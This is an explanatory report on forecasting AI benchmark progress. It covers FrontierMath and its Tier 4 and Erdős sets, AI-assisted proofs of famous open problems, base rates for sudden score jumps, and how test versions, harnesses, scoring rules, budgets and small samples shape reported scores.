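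There was also a dispute about access. *Thinking Machines* recounts that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and held nearly all the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI kept back. Both organisations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. The released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI later tested it. As on the ARC puzzles, the released model was different and used less test-time compute, so the lower score does not prove cheating.

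Independent tests took months to catch up with OpenAI's figure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives Epoch AI's ranking as of September 2025, with GPT-5 first at 24.83% and o3 fifth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 38% in November, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Google had no known access to the problems, so access can't have been necessary for scores this high.

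### Tier 4: quick steps to the ceiling

In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath, with 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had written as short research projects. Epoch AI suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved.

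| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | −2.6 |
| MATH | June 2022 | 50.3% | 0.0 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | below −3.9 |
| FrontierMath | December 2024 | about 25% (OpenAI's figure) | −1.1 |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 |
| Tier 4 | November 2025 | 19% | −1.4 |
| Tier 4 | January 2026 | 31% | −0.8 |
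| Tier 4 | May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 |
| Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

On MATH in 2022 and on FrontierMath in December 2024, a single new system multiplied the previous best score. Earlier scores did not indicate the size or date of either jump. On FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, several systems raised the best score in turn between July 2025 and May 2026, by an average of about 0.3 log-odds units a month. By January 2026, three scores lay on a fairly straight line, and extending it gave a forecast of about 65% by May. Progress then slowed, and the actual score in May was 48%.

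Extending the same line gives about 88% for September, but the actual score was 97.6%. The score had been below the line in May, so the final rise was faster than the earlier ones, though the difference is probably smaller than it looks in log-odds. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between May and September, and fixing wrong answer keys can raise scores even if the models haven't improved. The score was also so close to 100% that one more wrong answer would have lowered the log-odds by about 0.7.

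The May score came from a different kind of system, a set of cooperating AI agents that solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026). Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. But the system used its own tools and had no limit on model calls or generated text, whereas earlier FrontierMath tests generally had such limits. Some of the rise from 31% to 48% may be due to the harness and the computation, but the paper's result doesn't show how much.

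Developers disclose far less about recent models than Google did about Minerva, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much each cause contributed to these later rises. Reasoning models are the most likely main cause of the leap in late 2024, since mathematics has checkable answers, which suit their training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems meant only for top experts.

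### Open problems: near zero again

Once models could solve nearly every problem with a known answer, the next test was unsolved problems. The first big claim came in October 2025, when the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil said GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had in fact found solutions already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions of their own, including one on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

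Companies choose which successes to announce, so we can't tell from these results how often the models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures designed to measure this. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked them for difficulty and interest. A system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 of computation and 72 hours.

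Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved two of these on every attempt and the other three only on some. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

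The Lean requirement also lowers the score. An OpenAI model's proof on the unit distance problem took 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the prose version could cite. A model might find a solution but run out of budget before writing the formal proof.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that an unreleased OpenAI model produced and OpenAI published that month. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The 25% isn't a benchmark score, because the solvers could work under any conditions they liked, but it does show that the 3% of early September was a poor guide to how long the problems would stay open.

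### What others have checked

The most prominent claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens of output, a much larger scale than a $300 benchmark run.

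OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, after rumours that others had resolved two of the prize problems (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed this problem would be the next to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Because OpenAI didn't choose the problem at random, the result is better evidence about problems that experts were already close to solving than about famous open problems in general.

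Mathematicians interviewed by NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. OpenAI also released a Lean version. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement is the original problem and that the code matches any accompanying written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that one lemma in OpenAI's written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code does not verify the written proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

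On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result is half of another prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The committee checked that the Lean code stated the right problem and published the code. It didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof, which OpenAI had not released. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

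The best-checked claim is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, written with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had verified the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand.

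On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate Navier–Stokes paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released, and that no outsider had confirmed the result.

The Clay Institute's process is slower than any of these checks. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. It can't award a prize for any of these proofs before late 2028.

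## How often a slow start ends in a jump

The ARC-AGI puzzles and the mathematics tests are well known largely because their scores jumped. Few people write about benchmarks whose scores rose slowly or never moved, so the famous cases make jumps look more common than they are. A forecaster facing a new test with scores near zero needs a base rate, the share of similar tests on which scores jumped within a given time. The available counts measure slightly different things, but together they narrow the range of plausible base rates.

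### A count of 1,079 benchmark histories

The most useful count covers computer vision and language benchmarks up to mid-2021. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues took results for 3,765 benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository. They kept the histories in which the record had at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks use several measures. They then used a clustering program to sort the curves by shape.

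| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Flat start, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A slow start and then a burst appeared in 22% of the curves. This share is not the chance that a slow start ends in a burst, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A record that rose from 90% to 91% to 95% therefore looks much like one that rose from 2% to 18% to 80%. Every curve also ends at 1, so a flat start always leads to a rise, and a test where scores began low and stayed low can't appear as a flat curve.

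Most benchmarks whose scores stayed flat never entered the sample, because a benchmark needs progress to collect five records. Only 17% of the benchmarks qualified, though many of the others were left out because few researchers used them. The share of slow starts that ended in a burst depends heavily on how many flat histories are missing. It is half if one is missing for each of the 241 bursts, and a quarter if three are.

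The number of bursts is uncertain too. Ott and colleagues estimate that the repository covered only about a third of the papers with record results, and missing intermediate records make a gradual climb look sudden. Some bursts may also have taken years, since the clustering compared the shape of progress but not its speed.

### What a saturation count can't tell

A newer count shows where benchmarks end up. Akhtar and colleagues, who rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, recorded 14 properties of each one to see which went with saturation. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise in that gap:

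R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. An index near 1 means the top five models are tied within the noise, and an index near 0 means their scores clearly differ. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best was 98.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

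That standard error is larger than the usual one because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 would be about 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which they would label low saturation. Across the 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changes under the usual formula, but only 18% keep the same label, so the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the choice of formula.

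The index also describes a single date, so it gives the same value to a test whose scores rose in a month and one whose scores rose over ten years. It therefore can't show how often scores jump. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, but the first figure suggests that many tests saturate quickly. Some of these saturated without a fast rise, because new benchmarks that revise old ones, such as MMLU-Redux, can start with high scores.

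Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but benchmarks with private test questions were not. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-written test that remained hard despite long exposure, but models have since come close to the ceiling on its first version. Expert authorship may delay the rise in scores, but it is poor evidence that a test will stay hard.

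### Steps, slowdowns and a test that stayed low

Scores can go from low to high without a long flat stretch or a single jump. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields, appeared in early 2025. The best scores then were 8.0% on the full set and 13.4% on the text-only questions. On the full set, GPT-5 reached about 25% in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November. By September 2026, the best text-only score was 61.4%. The text-only score rose by 2.3 log-odds units in a little over a year and a half. Its average monthly gain in log-odds was less than half that on FrontierMath Tier 4 up to May 2026.

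The first scores were low partly by design, because the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. This made the exam look harder for AI than it was. Many recent benchmarks filter their questions in a similar way.

Scores rose faster on SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real problems reported in software projects. The best model solved 1.96% of its tasks in 2023. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, the best score was 49% by October 2024 and 80.9% at the end of 2025. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the scores don't form one curve, but most of the log-odds gain came in the first year. Progress then slowed, partly because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, some test cases reject correct solutions. A forecaster in late 2023 would have had one score and no trend to extend, as is common with new benchmarks.

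Scores on other tests rose less than people expected. One test measures how well a system recognises small images after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. Forecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best score to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but it reached 66.6%. This was the only one of the contest's four benchmarks where the score fell short of the forecast.

AI performance on the dungeon game NetHack stayed very low for at least four years. Researchers released a version for testing AI systems in 2020, and no program came close to finishing the game in a contest the next year. In 2024, the best of the leading language models tested got only about 1.5% of the way through on average, though these results predate the current models. The game takes tens of thousands of moves and a single mistake can end it, so small gains in skill add little to the score.

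### Jumps in other technologies

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden advances in 38 historical technology trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which superconductors work. It called an advance a "moderate" discontinuity if it brought 10 to 100 years of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, and a "large" one if it brought at least 100. It called a discontinuity "robust" if it clearly departed from the past trend.

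The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a large jump in crossing speed. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, a gain that would have taken roughly 350 years at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that planes had been improving for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Benchmarks with pass/fail scoring can hide progress in the same way.

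Twenty of the 38 trends (53%) had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one, according to AI Impacts (2015). Because many of the trends cover centuries, large, robust discontinuities occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend. These figures are upper limits because the project began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts (2019)), which creates the same selection problem as with the famous benchmarks. An informal review of 50 technologies found 12 big jumps, and its author guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet the stricter standard.

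The frequency of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Jumps occurred in 13 of the 16 trends for product features such as ship size, but in only two of the six trends for how well a product does its main job, and neither of those two had a large jump. Six trends are too few to settle whether the two kinds of measure really differ, but benchmarks seem closer to the second group. The ratings of chess programs, for example, rose so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

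Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress works badly when scores start near the bottom of a benchmark, because the result depends on the scale. On ARC-AGI-1, language models gained five percentage points in four years and then about 70 in less than one. At the earlier rate, that jump equals 57 years of progress measured in percentage points, but only about seven measured in log-odds. AI Impacts' thresholds therefore don't apply directly to tests scored in percentages.

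### Image recognition, proteins and Go

The best-known jump in image recognition packed about four years of progress into one. In the ImageNet contest, a system had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to about 16% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won. This is a jump in the sense used here, though AI Impacts did not count it as one because it fell short of ten years of progress. Grace also notes that the earlier trend was very short.

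Protein structure prediction had a flatter start. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at or below about 40 out of 100 for the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its redesigned successor scored 87 in 2020.

A larger rise followed the 2018 result. Grace found a similar pattern elsewhere. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump should raise forecasts for the following years as well.

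In Go, whether early progress looked flat depended on how people measured it. No program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board until October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. But a weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and programs given nine extra stones had beaten professionals in 2008, as had programs given four in 2012. Programs still needed about four in 2014, so AlphaGo was a real jump, but from a much higher level than people would have guessed from even games alone.

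AlphaGo also used far more computing power than earlier programs. *Discontinuous Progress*, a project page on jumps in technology, notes that AI Impacts listed Go as a particularly important case to check using ratings adjusted for hardware. Go was not among the 38 trends.

### A starting estimate

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is below 10%, and we want to estimate the chance that it will jump in the next twelve months. For the years before 2024, the best starting point is the 22% from Ott and colleagues. If we assume their benchmark histories lasted four years on average, that is about 6% a year. The chance for a benchmark near its floor was probably somewhat higher, around 10%, because it still had the whole steep part of the S-curve ahead of it.

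The recent rate is much higher. Since 2024, scores on six well-known tests have risen from below 10% to about 25% or more within ten months: the three ARC-AGI versions (counting only language models on the first), FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam. These tests are well known partly because their scores jumped, so the rate depends on how many similar tests stayed low. If there were two for each of these six, the yearly rate would be about 33%. With one it would be 50%, and with five about 17%.

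For a benchmark on which several leading companies report scores, a reasonable starting estimate is that a slow start has a one-in-three chance of ending in a jump each year, with a range of about 15% to 50%. If that chance stayed the same each year, a slow start would end in a jump within three years about 70% of the time. For a benchmark that the companies ignore, the older rate of about 10% a year is a better guide. These figures are judgments based on a guess about the missing cases, and they count apparent jumps as well as real breaks.

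Slow starts have probably ended in jumps more often since 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier ability has grown about twice as fast since April 2024, so a score passes through the steep part of the curve in about half the time. Companies now try each new model on the same few hard tests, so a higher score appears as soon as a model can achieve it. Benchmark makers also filter out questions that current models can answer, which creates more tests on which scores start near zero but higher scores are not far out of reach.

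The six cases are not independent, however. OpenAI announced o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath on the same day, and reasoning models probably contributed to all six rises. If jumps cluster when a new kind of model arrives, a year without a new kind of model could have far fewer jumps than average. The newest tests may also be harder in a different way, since an unsolved mathematical problem requires a result that nobody has found.

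## Stating the question: which score, on which version, under which conditions

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in early September 2026 was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which of two harnesses ARC Prize used to test GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster therefore has to specify which score will count before estimating it. The choice of version, tasks or testing conditions has changed results, sometimes by more than 35 points.

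### The version of the test

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and correcting them changes the scores. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so errors had affected 42% of the benchmark. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43.

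Scores for the same models roughly doubled on the corrected set. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, quotes 72.5% from a secondary leaderboard.

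The correction can explain nearly all of this rise, but only under generous assumptions. A score of 35.4% means solving 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems and gained credit for all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen to 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The reported scores are slightly higher, so luck or different settings probably added a little.

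Faulty tasks lower a benchmark's highest possible score until someone corrects them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. At least 59.4% of these problems, about 82 of them or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. If no system could pass any of the flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% the best model had reached by the end of 2025.

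The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and it cites other analyses that put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. Switching to a newer test doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and found about 30% of its tasks faulty.

Some benchmarks' questions change by design. LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, regularly gets new problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the hard problems in the set for the third quarter of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% for the end of that year, without naming a model or a problem set.

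According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the hard set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so the gap may be three problems. A different model, a different set or extra attempts could each explain the difference, and it isn't clear which did. The two figures barely conflict, because with so few problems, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

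The institute's own forecasting question will resolve at 33% or more, even if models do worse on later sets. This makes the answer clear but biases it upward, because each new set is another chance for a lucky result.

### The subset and the scoring rule

Two testers can use the same benchmark but different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives this as one possible reason why o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's test than in OpenAI's. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290.

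Scores on a public subset can also be a poor guide to scores on a private one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the official test, both with the standard harness. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set and expects lower scores on them.

The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. Published results for OSWorld 2.0, which tests AI systems on computer tasks, include 20.6% when only fully completed tasks count and 72.6% with partial credit on the benchmark's offline set. These figures use different scoring rules and different sets of tasks, so they shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

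Even a small change in the scoring rule can matter when scores are near zero. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's scoring was revised soon after launch. The baseline for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median player, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. This added about half a percentage point to scores, which is trivial at 60% but would double a score of 0.5%. That doubling is a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, more than a month of progress at the pace of spring 2026.

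A question also needs a rule for tasks that a model refuses to attempt. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to decline some questions in sensitive fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 93.18% if another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% if refusals counted as failures.

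### The harness and the tools

Astra's top scores on ARC-AGI-3 under two different harnesses show how much a harness can matter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings with each harness.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
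|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum setting. With reasoning at the maximum on both, switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 3.7 log-odds units, more than the 3.0 units by which Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness.

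OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including TNW's own, then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

A forecaster can't convert scores from one harness to the other by adding a fixed amount. OpenAI's similar memory settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a gain of 1.4 log-odds units, far less than Astra's 3.7. Some of that gap may come from the different games, but how well a model uses its stored reasoning probably matters too.

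The choice of harness depends on what the forecast is for. The standard harness is better for following a trend across companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can get from the model. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result under separate labels, so a question can name either one.

The question also needs to state which tools the model can use. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web, while Epoch AI lets them run Python on FrontierMath. Extra tools don't always raise the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a comparison in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app, where it could search the web and run code. It also solved six on Epoch AI's usual harness, which offered only Python.

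### Attempts and spending

Those two GPT-5 Pro runs each scored 13%, but they solved partly different problems, and together they solved eight, or 17%. A question worded only as "solved by GPT-5 Pro" could refer to either figure. The gap can grow with more attempts, so a question should specify the number of attempts and how a single answer is chosen from them.

Token limits are easy to overlook because they often appear only in technical notes. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on FrontierMath tenfold, after models had increasingly run into the old one. Gemini 3 Pro raised the Tier 4 record to 19% that month. Epoch AI reran some recent models under the new limit, but on a chart that includes older scores, the effect of the higher limit may look like progress in the models.

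A cost limit can also rule out the most discussed result. ARC Prize's policy caps a test run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more, so a question with the same cap would have excluded them all. A $20,000 cap would have included the 99.9% run but not the 62.7% run.

### Who runs the test, and when the question closes

Companies sometimes revise the scores they publish. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publication. For one of them, the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI changed 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run.

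Technical failures can also distort the results of independent tests. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and most such failures counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 scored 2%, and when a score is that low, losing one or two correct answers can make a large difference.

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 shows what can go wrong when forecasts are checked against results. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the final score on OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis was published. The result for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, covered only five of them. One question about OpenAI's risk ratings had no answer because OpenAI had dropped the category.

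The starting score can also affect forecasts. AI Digest updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened to include o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Early and late participants may therefore have reasoned from very different figures.

A question's closing date matters because scores can rise quickly. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness rose from 30% in late July 2026 to 63% in early September. ARC Prize also allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish its score, so a question should set one deadline for the model's release and a later one for the publication of its score.

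### Plateaus and jumps without a change in the models

Faulty tasks can make progress seem to stall, and fixing them can then make it seem to leap. Both effects probably occurred to some extent on FrontierMath Tier 4. If models could get no credit for the 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, the highest possible score on the old set was only about 60%.

In log-odds, the best score rose half as fast from January to May 2026 as in the previous six months. With scores rescaled for the 60% ceiling, the monthly gain shrank by only about a fifth, so the faulty problems may explain most of the slowdown.

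The AI co-mathematician, which had scored 48% on the original set, scored 75.6% on the corrected one, according to the leaderboard that Digital Applied quotes. That increase is 1.2 of the 3.8 log-odds units between the 48% record in May and Astra's 97.6% in September. If the system itself had not changed, about a third of the apparent jump came from the correction.

The best way to detect such an effect is to find a system that was tested both before and after the change. The difference between its two scores is roughly the effect of the change, and the rest of the rise is more likely to be progress. If there is no such system, the next best source is the benchmark's changelog. A simultaneous rise in many existing models' scores, with little change in their ranking, can also suggest such an effect, as happened with the corrected FrontierMath.

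When scores plateau and different companies' models keep failing the same tasks, those tasks may be very hard or broken, and someone has to check them to find out which. Even two broken tasks can matter on a small test. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, which added about four points to its score.

### A model question

FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures, is a good subject for a forecast because its best score is near zero and Epoch AI fixed the budget from the start. However, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October 2026, and later models may learn those solutions in training. A model that only reproduced them would score 25%. The question below still includes all 68 conjectures so that a single published score can settle it, so a forecaster has to allow for the known solutions.

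> What will be the highest score on FrontierMath Erdős, as a percentage of problems solved, for any AI system released by 31 December 2027? A system counts as released once anyone outside the company that made it can use it, even if access is limited. The score must come from a test that Epoch AI ran itself and published by 31 January 2028. The test must use the 68 problems of 1 September 2026. Problems that Epoch AI withdraws as faulty or adds later do not count towards the total. The system gets one attempt at each problem, on Epoch AI's standard harness with its tools, and may use at most $300 of computation and 72 hours per problem. A problem is solved only if Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof of Epoch AI's formal statement. Partial progress, refusals and technical failures count as unsolved. If Epoch AI changes the budget, the harness or the scoring rule, only scores under the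 original rules count. If it corrects a score by 31 January 2028, the corrected score replaces the old one. The starting point is GPT-6 Astra's score of 3%, or two of 68 problems, on 1 September 2026.

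## Reading progress in a score near zero

Four of the first five models that Epoch AI tested on FrontierMath Erdős solved none of its problems. A model that scores zero may be close to solving many of the tasks or have no chance on any of them. To tell which, a forecaster needs to know how much of the score is luck and usually also needs a finer measure than the score.

### How little one success proves

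Suppose a model solves 1 task out of 50. Its true rate is the share it would solve if given a very large number of similar tasks, and the usual 95% range for that rate is about 0.05% to 10.6%. A model with a true rate of 10.6% would solve one task or none only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.05% would solve at least one only 2.5% of the time. The range is five and a half units wide in log-odds, which is five and a half years of progress at the logistic example's pace of one unit a year.

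A model that solves none of the 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, since a model with that rate fails all 50 nearly one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n attempts put the true rate below roughly 3/n, so 500 failures would lower the limit to 0.6%. For Astra's two successes out of 68, the range is about 0.4% to 10%.

Comparisons between models are just as unreliable. If one model solves 1 of 50 tasks and its successor solves 4, the score has quadrupled. But when two equally good models solve a total of five tasks, the newer one gets at least four of them about 18% of the time. Luck also inflates the frontier score, which is the highest score among the models tested. If ten models all have a true rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of them scores 6% or more on 50 tasks is 56%.

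These ranges treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, which suits a question about how good a model is at such tasks in general. If a question is about a fixed set of problems, as the model question on FrontierMath Erdős is, only luck within the attempts matters, and the ranges are usually too wide. For example, a model that solves the same two problems on every run and no others will always score 3%.

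### Ten steps, all or nothing

Scoring rules can hide progress even on a very large test. Suppose each task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step independently has the same chance p of being right, the score is p^10.

| Chance of getting a step right | Score | Expected number solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
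| 0.8 | 10.7% | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 17.4 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 29.9 |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has improved a lot, but its score is still under 3%. The next increase of the same size, to 0.9, adds 32 percentage points to the score. Converting scores to log-odds removes most of this apparent jump, since each of the first four increases of 0.1 in the per-step rate adds between 1.4 and 1.8 units. However, a small test usually misses the early progress. With 50 tasks, a model with a per-step rate of 0.5 scores zero about 95% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.6 does so about 74% of the time.

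Steps are rarely independent. A model that checks its work can fix a wrong step, which raises the score above p^10. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the chance of success per step is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, the average is 0.7, but the score is 17.5% instead of the 2.8% given by 0.7^10.

If a single step is much harder than the rest, the score instead stays low until the model learns that step. With nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.03, the score is 2.7%, and further improvement on the nine easy steps adds almost nothing. Nothing in the table helps predict when the model will learn the hard step.

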